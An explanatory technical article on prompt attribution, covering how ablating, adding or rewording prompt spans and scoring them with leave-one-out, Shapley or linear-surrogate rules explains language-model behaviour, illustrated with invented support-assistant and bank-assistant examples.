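# Explaining language model behaviour by ablating and editing the prompt, and why the results rarely say how to fix it

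## What it means to explain an output by its prompt

Prompt attribution is the study of which parts of a prompt caused a language model to respond as it did. A language model is a program that continues text, and its prompt is all the text it receives before it responds: the developer's standing instructions, retrieved documents, worked examples, the conversation so far and the user's latest request. In a working product, the prompt can run to many pages written by several people who did not coordinate. When the product does something nobody wanted, the cause may be one sentence, a conflict between two sentences, or behaviour learned in training rather than anything in the prompt.

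A shop's support assistant might apologise in nearly every reply, even to customers who only asked about opening hours. The cause could be the line in its prompt that tells it to show empathy for the customer's frustration, or the three sample conversations further down, which all open with "Sorry". Reading the prompt more closely won't show which it is, but deleting the empathy line and running the assistant again might. Much of the field consists of more careful versions of that experiment. Researchers treat a part of the prompt, such as an instruction, a sentence or a paragraph, as a unit, here called a span. They then give it an attribution score, a number that measures how much the span contributes to the behaviour. A positive score means that the span increases the behaviour.

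### Tokens, probabilities and samples

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a response by sampling, software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again, repeating until the response ends. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce an apology on one run and none on the next. A natural measure is therefore the behaviour rate, which is the share of sampled responses that show the behaviour.

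*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) points out that running a system again on the same input might produce the change one was looking for. The claim "this sentence caused the apology" therefore has to be restated in terms of probabilities, for instance that deleting the sentence lowers the apology rate from 80% to 15%.

Another measurement avoids sampling. It starts from a fixed response R, made up of tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, which the model may have produced earlier or which a researcher may have written by hand. The probability of the whole response, as Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, set it out, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the prompt and the response tokens before it. Products of many small numbers soon become unmanageably tiny, so researchers take logarithms,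 which turn the product into a sum:

log p(R | prompt) = log p(r₁ | prompt) + log p(r₂ | prompt, r₁) + log p(r₃ | prompt, r₁, r₂) + …

To compute this log-probability, one feeds the prompt and the complete response R into the model together. At each position the model outputs probabilities for the next token, and the program records the probability of the token that actually comes next in R, even if the model ranked another token higher. This technique, called teacher forcing, takes a single pass through the model and generates no text. If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.36, and its natural log-probability is about −1.02. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −0.34 per token, which makes responses of different lengths easier to compare.

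Teacher forcing gives essentially the same result every time, and it detects changes in the probability of responses too rare to appear in a reasonable number of samples. However, it measures the probability of only one exact wording. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that states the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If removing a source changed the answer to "3,475,000 meters", the original wording would have become less likely, but the claim would be the same. If the answer changed to "At least 3,000 kilometers", the claim itself would be different. The example concerns sources in the training data, but deleting a sentence from a prompt can also change an answer's wording without changing its meaning.

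### Causing a response and supporting it

Worledge and colleagues named the two senses of "attribution" in this literature. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support what the model wrote, like those cited in a footnote, while contributive attribution finds sources that caused the model to write it.

Text in the prompt can cause an answer without supporting it, as when a model misreads a true sentence. Suppose a retrieved news article contains the sentence "The bridge, closed since 2016, reopened in 2019", and the model answers that the bridge closed in 2019. A search for corroboration would find nothing in the article to support that answer. But deleting the sentence would probably remove the wrong answer, because the model got it from there. Contributive attribution identifies the sentence, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a similar case to argue that it can help verify or correct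 a model's statements. The reverse can happen when a model answers from what it learned in training and the prompt happens to include a document stating the same fact. The document is a good citation for the answer, but deleting it would not change the answer.

Corroboration does not depend on the model because, as Worledge and colleagues note, the same sources would still support the output if a different model had produced it. A contributive score holds for one model reading one prompt. Prompt attribution is contributive. It compares the response with what the same model would have produced without a given span of the prompt, whereas the study of training-data influence compares it with what a model trained without some document would have produced.

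### Removing text, adding text and measuring influence

Researchers probe a prompt by removing text, adding text, or leaving the text alone and estimating its influence from quantities inside the model. All three methods are older than today's chatbots, and most early work used them to explain classifiers, programs that sort an input into one of a few categories.

An ablation runs a model with part of its input deleted or masked. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied it to small neural networks that judged the sentiment of film reviews. They erased a word, recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, and averaged over the test examples that contained the word. Words like "masterpiece" and "dreadful" scored high. The negative scores were more useful, because they marked words whose removal improved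 the model's judgement. In the favourable phrase "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", the word "skip" scored −0.83. Li and colleagues sorted such cases into patterns (irony, concessions, sentiment words used only to describe the plot). This gave a clear diagnosis of the errors, but they left the remedy to future work.

Deleting one word at a time misses words that matter only in combination. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost define an explanation as a minimal set of words whose joint removal changes the predicted class. The set for one web page that a classifier had labelled as adult content contained six words, including "welcome". Martens and Provost recalled that such sites often greet visitors with a notice asking them to confirm their age, which explained why a word that first looked like a mistake was in the set.

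Another way to handle this difficulty is to delete many random subsets of the input and fit a simple model to the results. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced this method as LIME. LIME removes random sets of words, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a linear formula with one weight per word, giving more importance to versions close to the original. The formula is called a surrogate model because it stands in for the classifier and is simple enough to read. LIME showed that a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy relied partly on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. In this case the explanations did help with a fix, as non-experts who used LIME were able to improve a classifier of this kind by changing the features it relied on. Ribeiro and colleagues also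 noted that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", the presence or absence of a particular patch can't explain the label. The counterpart in a prompt might be the formality of the whole text, which no single deletion removes.

Adding text to a prompt can reveal effects that removing text misses. Suppose a prompt says "Answer in French" at the top and again at the bottom. Deleting either line leaves the replies in French, so removal credits neither. Adding either line to a prompt that has neither switches the replies to French. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, takes both results into account. It adds the spans one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each makes when added, so each line in the French example gets half the credit. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017)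 shows that LIME and several other methods share one form, a base value plus a sum of scores, and proves that only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions within that form. The base value and scores must add up to the model's output, an absent feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if its contribution grows or stays the same from one model to another.

Adding words can also test wording that is not in the prompt yet, which removal cannot do. That makes it similar to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed for automated decisions about people in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their main example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and would have been offered it with an income of £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people act as well as understand, and this one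 does because it gives the value that would have to change and what it would have to become. Goethals and colleagues apply the approach to prompts. They mostly mask words or sentences with underscores and use a separate classifier to check whether the output has become, say, less toxic. A counterfactual prompt is any changed version of a prompt that someone runs to see what the model would have done, whether the change deletes, adds or rewords. Prompts allow far more changes than loan applications do, because a sentence can be reworded in endless ways, while an application has a handful of fields with obvious alternative values.

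The remaining kind of probe leaves the prompt unchanged. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient is the rate at which an output score would change if those numbers changed slightly. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) borrowed the method from image recognition and treated a large gradient as a sign that the decision was sensitive to that part of the word's embedding. Integrated gradients, a refinement, adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline input to the real one. As *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) explains, these methods yield one score per dimension of the embedding, which researchers then combine into a score per word. Other probes of this kind use attention weights, the internal numbers that govern how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one.

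Gradients take little compute, since one forward and one backward pass cover every token, but they require access to the model's internals, which providers of closed commercial models do not give. They also measure the effect of a very small change to the input, whereas deleting an instruction is a large one. Li and Jurafsky, who had both worked on the 2015 paper, acknowledged this limitation a year later with Monroe, calling the assumption that the score is a linear combination of input features "overly strong". Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that attention nearly matched their ablation-based scores on one model but did poorly on another.

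### From a score to an edit

In February 2026 Tang, Pitis and McIlraith, in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, complained that analyses of this sort work "often at token granularity or without actionable edits at the prompt-span level", and offered a repair method. The complaint about tokens is the weaker one. It fits gradient methods and the early word-by-word studies, but not *ContextCite*, the one work they cite for it, which mainly scores sentences. Anyone can also add up token scores over a sentence. The complaint about edits is more serious, because a score for existing text may suggest deleting it but does not supply better wording.

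*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard of success for research on the inner workings of neural networks that can also be applied to prompt explanations. The paper calls a finding actionable if it guides a decision that people would not otherwise have made, and grades findings on concreteness and validation. For the apologising assistant, "the tone instructions matter" is neither concrete nor validated. "Delete the empathy line" is concrete, and it becomes validated when someone deletes the line and shows that the assistant apologises less often on questions that were not used in the diagnosis. The paper also asks that the action beat standard alternatives and leave unrelated capabilities intact.

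An actionable edit to a prompt is a specific change to its text that someone can apply and that improves the behaviour on new inputs without making the assistant worse at its task. Advice to "soften the tone section" does not qualify because it is not a specific change. Nor does a rewording that works only on the dozen conversations where somebody noticed the problem. Deleting the empathy line may well stop the apologies, but it does not qualify if it also makes the assistant curt with a customer whose parcel has disappeared.

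Getting from an observed behaviour to such an edit takes several steps, and by Tang and colleagues' account analyses often stop once they have scored the text:

1. State the behaviour precisely enough that a person or a program can decide whether a given response shows it.
2. Measure it on the unchanged prompt, with enough samples to see how much it varies by chance.
3. Divide the prompt into spans and score them with one or more of the probes.
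4. Check the scores against fresh runs that played no part in computing them.
5. Write the edit, down to the exact words to delete, replace or add.
6. Run the edited prompt on new inputs, measure both the behaviour and the quality of the task, and compare the result with a rewrite by someone who never saw the scores.

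## Choosing the behaviour to measure, the spans to test and the text that replaces them

Before scoring anything, someone who wants to know why the shop's assistant apologises has to decide which number stands for "apologises", where to divide the prompt, and what to leave in place of a span that comes out. Each decision can change the answer. Goethals and colleagues faced all of them when they adapted counterfactual explanations from classifiers to generative systems, and they list four challenges:

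1. A classifier returns a label or a score, while a language model returns open-ended text, which offers no obvious quantity to compare. They get one by scoring the text with a separate classifier, which they treat as part of the system being explained.
2. Most older methods treat the input as an unordered set of features. A prompt has grammar and word order, so someone must choose its units. They use words in two case studies and sentences in a third.
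3. The explanation depends on which combinations of units a search tries and on what replaces them. The right replacement varies with the purpose, so their framework leaves it open.
4. Outputs vary from run to run, so they sample repeatedly and ask whether a change moves some summary of the scores, such as the average, past a threshold.

### A fixed response or a behaviour rate

The log-probability of a fixed response and the behaviour rate can rank the lines of a prompt differently, because the log-probability covers the whole response and the behaviour may be one word of it. Suppose the behaviour is apologising and the assistant replied "Sorry about that! We open at nine." Deleting the empathy line lowers the probability of "Sorry" from 0.8 to 0.2, which reduces the log-probability by 1.39. Deleting the line with the opening hours lowers the probability of "nine" from 0.9 to 0.1, which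 reduces it by 2.20. If nothing else changes, the opening-hours line gets the higher score, although it has nothing to do with apologising.

One option is to score only the words that matter. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes a software library that computes the log-probability of any target string. The target could be just "Sorry", though that would miss "Apologies". Subtracting the log-probability of a matching reply without the apology also helps, because the opening-hours line affects both replies and most of its effect cancels out.

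Teacher forcing also keeps the response's earlier words in place. After "Sorry", the words "about that" are likely no matter what the prompt contains. For this reason, Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that re-scoring the original response and generating a new one answer different questions. Nguyen also applied integrated gradients to a small open model answering 120 factual questions, dividing credit for each next word between the prompt and the response so far. The response so far received 29% of the credit, compared with 25% for the user's question and 10% for the system prompt. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such a result that the prompt hardly mattered.

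Gradient methods can rank prompt tokens differently depending on whether they measure influence on an output token's probability or on its log-probability. When Nguyen compared the two rankings, their correlation was only 0.47, where 1 would mean the same order. Deleting one span at a time avoids this problem, since the deletion that lowers a probability most also lowers its logarithm most.

Many commercial models return only text, without log-probabilities. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) instead generate a new response to each altered prompt and measure its similarity to the original response. Their similarity measures ranked spans differently from the log-probability, though BERTScore came fairly close. Where the log-probability is available, it did better in their automated tests, but the 88 machine-learning practitioners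 they surveyed more often judged the BERTScore explanations faithful. For the apology problem, similarity has the same weakness as the log-probability, because a reply can differ from the original in many ways besides the apology.

The behaviour rate measures apologies only if the classifier can recognise them. If deleting a line makes the assistant write "Unfortunately" instead of "Sorry", a program that searches for "sorry" will report an improvement that customers wouldn't notice. Word searches can also produce false positives. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM Analyzer, a tool that lets users count the responses that contain a given word, such as the name of the correct drug in a medical question. That rule would also count a response advising against the drug.

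The explanation also depends on which summary statistic is used. Goethals and colleagues ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times on GPT-2, an early language model, and scored the sentiment of each story. Without the word "horrible", the average sentiment rose above zero, so the word explains the negative average. But many of the new stories were still negative. Someone who wanted very negative stories to be rare would have needed a different explanation, and might not have found one.

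### How much of a difference is noise

Suppose the assistant apologises in about half its replies, and someone samples 30 replies to one prompt. The standard error, or typical chance error, of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the rate and N is the number of replies. Here it is √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points. An attribution score compares two such rates, and the standard error of their difference is √(9² + 9²), or about 13 points. A 95% interval extends about 25 points on each side of the measured difference, so a measured drop of 10 points is compatible with anything from a true drop of 35 points to a true rise of 15.

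Halving the error takes four times as many samples:

| Replies per prompt | Standard error of one rate near 50% | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 32 points |
| 10 | 16 points | 22 points |
| 30 | 9 points | 13 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 7 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |

Detecting a true 10-point drop four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 390 replies to each prompt. LLM Analyzer samples five replies per altered prompt, and Goethals and colleagues usually sample ten. LLM Analyzer averages out some of the noise by combining many altered prompts into each score, but comparing two individual prompts with so few replies can reveal only very large effects.

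The formula is unreliable for rare behaviours. If none of 30 replies contains an apology, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were certainly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. For zero out of 30, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 11%. In their simulations, nominal 95% intervals from the usual formula were too narrow even with 100 observations, containing the true value only 92.5% of the time. They also warn about clustered data. Three replies to each of ten customer questions carry less information about new questions than one reply to each of thirty.

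Testing many spans makes the problem worse. If someone deletes each sentence of a 16-sentence prompt in turn and samples 30 replies each time, some deletion will look effective by luck, even if none of the sentences affects apologies. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate the size of this effect for a program that picks the best of several rewritten prompts, and the same arithmetic applies here. The largest of 16 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.03 for four draws. With a standard deviation of 9 points, the top sentence will therefore seem to account for about 16 points of the apology rate. All 16 scores also share one measurement of the unchanged prompt, so if that measurement is 9 points too high by chance, every sentence's estimated effect rises by 9 points.

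In Hu and Tang's experiments, Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version did best on a fixed set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on fresh questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring both the starting and the current instruction on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The equivalent precaution in prompt attribution is to rerun the top-scoring deletion and the unchanged prompt with new samples.

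Running both prompts on the same varied set of customer questions also reduces noise in the comparison, because only questions whose outcome changes between prompts contribute to it. The standard error of the difference is then √((q − d²)/N), where q is the share of questions whose outcome changes, d is the difference in rates and N is the number of questions. With 30 questions, one reply to each, a q of 20% and a difference of 10 points, using the same questions lowers the standard error from 13 points to 8.

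### Where to cut the prompt

Suppose an assistant is instructed "Never give out a customer's address" and gives one out in 2% of tests where a stranger asks. Deleting the whole sentence raises the rate to 10%. Deleting only "Never" leaves "Give out a customer's address" and raises the rate to 60%. The word therefore scores −58 points and the sentence −8, but the extra 50 points come from the opposite command, which the deletion created. The word's score also doesn't identify what to edit, because "Never" can't be improved on its own and the unit to edit is the whole prohibition.

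Converting token scores into sentence scores does not solve this. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores over each sentence, and notes that methods based on altering the input can test a sentence directly. The two procedures measure different things, because an average of single-word effects includes the effect of the reversed command and, in a long sentence, dilutes the effect of the one word that matters.

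Scores for large spans, by contrast, can miss what the parts do. If one line of a paragraph encourages apologies and another discourages them, deleting the paragraph may change nothing, so it scores near zero. Even a correct high score can be too vague to use. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that declines to recommend a restaurant to a customer who dislikes raw meat. Sentence scores pointed to the right two sentences, but did not show whether the model's answer depended on steak tartare being the only dish. The paper's tool, also called CafGa, lets users mark spans by hand, and a user who separated "signature" and "only dish" from the rest found that both contributed. The tool's fidelity score, which tracks how the prediction changes as high-scoring spans are removed or added, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

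LLM Analyzer uses grammar to choose spans. Cheng and colleagues object to testing single words because it requires many more runs, deleting them produces ungrammatical text, and they do not match the phrases and claims people reason with. Their program identifies which words depend on others and which of those dependent words are optional. In "The patient reports trouble sleeping and intense pain in the neck", deleting "neck" alone would leave "in" without an object, so the program treats "in the neck" as one span. Deleting "pain" also removes "intense" and "in the neck", which depend on it. Users can merge small spans into larger ones. When the program made deletions in 5,000 sentences from five fields, including medicine and law, an average of 97.2% of the results contained no new grammatical errors. But a deletion that leaves grammatical text, such as "Give out a customer's address", does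 not necessarily test a useful span.

A program can also split a system prompt along its visible structure. *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) splits prompts at headings, list items and connecting words, then has a language model merge fragments that are too short and divide sentences that run on. A unit can also consist of separate pieces. Captum lets users group features and alter them together, so someone could delete both copies of "Answer in French" from the earlier example and see their joint effect.

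Another option is to start with large spans and divide only those that score highly, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues do, going from paragraphs or sentences down to phrases or words. This saves runs, but it misses lines whose effects cancel out within a paragraph, because that paragraph scores low and is never divided. The saving matters because smaller spans mean more deletions to test, which leaves fewer replies for each. For example, 1,020 replies are enough to test the unchanged prompt and 16 sentence deletions with 60 replies each, or the unchanged prompt and 203 word deletions with five replies each. With only five replies each, noise would hide nearly every effect, and any of the 203 deletions could score highly by chance.

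There is little evidence on which span size is best. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that their practitioners had no significant preference between sentence-level and mixed explanations. In Boyle and colleagues' study, experts chose hand-segmented explanations over two automatic kinds in 64% of comparisons, but there were only four experts, and they judged helpfulness rather than accuracy. *Tokengeist* (2026) compared sentences with words for three scoring methods and found that the better unit depended on the method. Sentences worked better for simple averages of attention weights, which tend to concentrate on punctuation. A method based on repeated subsampling could make use of words but was then too slow. For editing a system prompt, the complete instruction is a sensible default, because deleting or rewording it leaves a prompt that still makes sense. Smaller pieces are worth testing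 once an instruction's effect has held up in new samples.

### What to leave in the gap

Once a span comes out, something has to take its place, even if that is nothing at all. For the instruction "Show empathy for the customer's frustration", the main choices are these:

| Replacement | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | (nothing) | How would the assistant behave if the prompt lacked this line? |
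| Mask | "____" | How would it behave if a line stood here but its content were hidden? |
| Neutral filler | "The shop's logo is a green kite." | Does the line's content matter, or only the presence of text? |
| Paraphrase | "Acknowledge it when a customer is upset." | Does the effect depend on the exact wording? |
| Reversed instruction | "Do not comment on the customer's feelings." | Can an instruction in this place suppress the behaviour? |

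Plain deletion is still common. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), for example, drops sentences and joins the rest. Goethals and colleagues replace the text with underscores to indicate that some input is present but hidden, and they got comparable results with dedicated mask tokens. *Learning from Prompt itself* puts neutral text in the gap.

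Differences between the results can be informative. If deleting the empathy line stops the apologies and paraphrasing it does too, the original wording was probably responsible, perhaps because "frustration" implies that something has gone wrong. If only deletion stops them, the line's meaning is the more likely cause. Reversing the instruction gives the result that is easiest to misread. The reversed line tells the model not to apologise, so it might stop apologies that came from the sample conversations. That would show how to suppress the behaviour, but not that the original line caused it.

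Replacing one fact with another tests whether the model uses the fact correctly. In a worked example from Cheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 recommends the drug nitrofurantoin for a urinary infection in a patient who is 22 weeks pregnant. Deleting the stage of pregnancy would show whether mentioning it matters. Changing it to 38 weeks, when the drug is no longer appropriate, shows whether the model responds to the number. After this change, GPT-3.5 usually stopped recommending the drug, but not always, a safety problem that deletion could not have revealed.

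### The objection that altered prompts are unnatural

Altering a prompt can produce text unlike anything the model normally reads, and the model may then react to the oddity rather than to the missing information. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think the usual form of this objection is too weak. They argue that, for a particular trained model, replacing part of the input clearly caused the change in output, even if a different model that was used to such inputs might have reacted differently.

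Their own objection is that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its training data. On inputs unlike that data, the output depends heavily on accidents such as the random numbers that initialised the model. In their example, a classifier learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and an explainer then replaces each word with a mask token. The resulting scores still describe the model, but every one depends on its output for the mask token by itself, about which the training data taught it nothing.

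Hase and colleagues propose training the model on inputs with random parts removed, so that ablated inputs resemble its training data. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on ablated inputs. The method works for someone who trains their own classifier, but a shop that rents a commercial model cannot retrain it this way. Even if it could, it would be explaining a new model rather than the one that kept apologising.

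Another remedy is to replace the word with something plausible. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, use a language model to suggest words that fit the context, then average the prediction over those replacements. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, tested this with six metrics on three datasets and found no evidence that it beats deleting each word. One reason is that deleting a single word barely reduced the classifiers' accuracy, so there was little for a replacement to improve. The other is that the language model may suggest the original word. In "a complete waste of time", the suggested replacement for "time" will nearly always be "time", so the word gets a score near zero however much the classifier relies on it. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives a causal argument for drawing replacements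 independently of the surrounding text: removing a feature should break its connection with the rest. This avoids putting the same word back, but it can produce nonsense.

How unnatural an altered text is depends on the model as well as the replacement. Hase and colleagues found that mask tokens did relatively little harm with BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in masked words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, found the opposite with Gemma-2b, a small instruction-tuned model. They altered between 10% and 50% of the tokens in film-review sentences and counted a result as unnatural if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the originals. Mask tokens made at least 93% of the sentences unnatural. Deletion did so for 20% to 81%, depending on which method chose the tokens, and rewriting by a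 second language model for 1% to 11%. With a version of Gemma trained for the task, no replacement made more than 3% of the sentences unnatural. However, the second model's rewrites were meant to change the predicted label, so they added new evidence as well as removing the old.

Deleting a 30-token instruction also moves every later token 30 places forward and puts different sentences next to each other. Hase and colleagues compared deletion with blocking the model's attention to the removed tokens, which leaves the other tokens in their places. Deletion did worse by up to 4.7 points of accuracy in one comparison, on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier. Blocking attention requires access to the model's internals, but anyone can replace the instruction with neutral filler of the same length. If the filler and the deletion change the apology rate by the same amount, the shift in position is probably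 not responsible. Testing several different fillers is safer than testing one, because a filler's content may itself affect the assistant's replies.

This objection is much weaker for whole instructions than for masks and single-word deletions, which nobody would deploy. A system prompt without its empathy line is an ordinary system prompt, and if the shop is considering removing the line, it is exactly the prompt that customers would get. The shop then needs to know about any effect of moving the later sentences forward.

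## Scoring each span by removing or adding it

After choosing a behaviour, a set of spans and what to leave in their place, one still has to choose a rule for turning the measurements into a score for each span. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) treats this choice as separate from how to remove text and what to measure. In the example below, the same line of a prompt scores zero, about 20 points or 50 points depending on the rule, even though the measurements have no noise.

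The example is invented. A bank's assistant sometimes discloses an account number to someone who has not proved their identity. Three lines of its prompt are under suspicion:

- U: "Resolve requests quickly."
- R: "Customer satisfaction comes first."
- G: "Never reveal account numbers."

The rest of the prompt stays in place throughout. The bank measures the disclosure rate for every combination of the three lines, with so many replies that chance error is negligible:

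| Lines present | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| U | 0.60 |
| R | 0.60 |
| U and R | 0.60 |
| G | 0.02 |
| U and G | 0.30 |
| R and G | 0.30 |
| U, R and G (the prompt in use) | 0.30 |

Either U or R alone raises the rate from 0.10 to 0.60, and adding the other has no further effect. G lowers the rate in every case, but it doesn't fully offset the increase from U or R.

In the formulas below, N is the set of all n spans, and v(S) is the behaviour rate when the prompt contains only the spans in S and the text that always stays. A log-probability can replace the rate.

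### Removing one line or adding one line

The leave-one-out effect of a span is the measure on the full prompt minus the measure without that span:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

For U this is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, and R gets the same score. For G it is 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30. Computing all the scores takes n + 1 runs, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion, where a run measures one version of the prompt. With a log-probability, a run is a single pass through the model, but with a behaviour rate it may take hundreds of replies. This is practical for a prompt of sixteen instructions, but much less so for the long prompts that Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) score token by token in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, so they developed an estimate that takes less computation.

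The add-one-in effect starts from the other end, with a minimal prompt that contains none of the spans:

AOI(i) = v({i}) − v(∅)

U and R each score 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, and G scores 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08. This method also takes n + 1 runs. G's score is small partly because the minimal prompt has a disclosure rate of only 0.10, so no line could lower it by more than 10 percentage points. A safety instruction will often look weak when tested in a prompt that rarely leads the model to misbehave.

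Comparing scores across papers requires checking their sign conventions. Tang and colleagues measure a safety margin, which goes up when behaviour improves, and compute the leave-one-out score as the margin without the span minus the margin with it. In their work, a positive leave-one-out score therefore indicates a harmful span, while a positive add-one-in score indicates a protective one.

Leave-one-out misses the most effective deletion in the example, which is removing U and R together. This leaves only G and cuts the disclosure rate from 0.30 to 0.02. Leave-one-out never runs that prompt, and it scores both U and R at zero, as if neither line mattered. An editing rule based on these scores would keep both lines. Tang and colleagues' rule, for example, deletes an existing span only when its leave-one-out score passes a threshold.

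The zeros can also lead to a wrong conclusion about where the behaviour comes from. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts leave-one-out to judge whether the model relied on the prompt or on its training. It sets negative scores to zero, and if no positive score remains, it labels every part of the prompt as information the model had already learned in training. The bank's scores are 0, 0 and −0.30, so this rule would attribute the disclosures to training, even though removing both U and R would almost eliminate them.

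Duplicated content is common in real prompts. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, checked questions about long documents such as financial reports. In 19.5% of the questions in their main sample, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the location the benchmark listed as evidence. For each of four models, they then took 25 to 32 questions that had such copies and that the model had answered correctly, and covered parts of the document. Covering only the listed location left 76% to 94% of the answers correct, while covering every copy left 20% to 53% correct. Yuan and colleagues conclude that covering one location tests whether that location is necessary, while covering all of them tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test shows which copy the model read.

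Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that repeating an instruction adds no information and should not make it look more important. They score each span by how much information it adds about the output beyond the rest of the prompt, and they prove that two exact copies of an instruction then both score zero. This fits poorly with their own illustration, in which two people give the same directions to a café and the first gets the credit. If a repeated instruction causes a behaviour that someone is trying to stop, scoring both copies zero hides the cause.

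### The Shapley value

The Shapley value tests each span in more than one setting, because it averages the span's effect over every order of adding the spans to the minimal prompt. The order only determines which spans are already present when another arrives. Each span keeps its usual position in the text. With three lines there are six orders:

| Order of adding | Change from U | Change from R | Change from G |
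|---|---|---|---|
| U, R, G | 0.50 | 0 | −0.30 |
| U, G, R | 0.50 | 0 | −0.30 |
| R, U, G | 0 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| R, G, U | 0 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| G, U, R | 0.28 | 0 | −0.08 |
| G, R, U | 0 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Average | 0.213 | 0.213 | −0.227 |

Whichever of U and R comes first gets all the credit for the damage, and each comes first equally often, so their scores are equal. Every row adds up to 0.20, the difference between the full prompt's rate of 0.30 and the minimal prompt's 0.10, so the averages also add up to 0.20.

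The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same set S precedes span i:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of spans in S. For U, the empty set has a weight of 1/3, {R} and {G} have 1/6 each, and {R, G} has 1/3. This gives 0.50/3 + 0/6 + 0.28/6 + 0/3 = 0.213, as in the table.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses the Shapley value to share revenue among the documents that a language model summarises. Its defining properties suit this purpose. For example, the shares add up to the total, and documents that always contribute equally get equal shares. Someone repairing a prompt may not need to divide a total this way. Deleting U alone changes nothing, although its score of 0.213 could be read as predicting a 21-point drop in disclosures. Deleting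 both lines cuts disclosures by 28 points, not the 43 points that their combined score of 0.427 would suggest.

Computing exact Shapley values requires running all 2ⁿ versions of the prompt: 8 for three spans and 65,536 for sixteen. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which scores retrieved documents, notes that exact computation is feasible only for small numbers of them. The common alternative is to sample M random orders, which takes about M × n runs. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, use 50 orders for contexts of about ten sentences. They reduce the computation per run by training a small network to estimate how useful a set of sentences is, instead of running the language model. They also prove a limit on the error from sampling orders. For ten spans, 50 orders and a measure between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.49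 with 95% confidence, which is too loose to be useful. Typical errors are far smaller. In the bank example, sampling 50 orders would give U's score a standard error of about 3 points.

### A linear surrogate

As in LIME, a linear surrogate has one weight for each span:

predicted v(S) = b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the spans i in S

Least squares sets the base value b and the weights to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and measured rates. When the fit covers all the subsets equally, each weight is the average rate with the span present minus the average rate with it absent. The four prompts that contain U have an average rate of 0.45 and the four without it 0.255, so U's weight is 0.195. R has the same weight. For G the averages are 0.23 and 0.475, so its weight is −0.245. Game theorists call this score the Banzhaf value, after a measure of power in voting.

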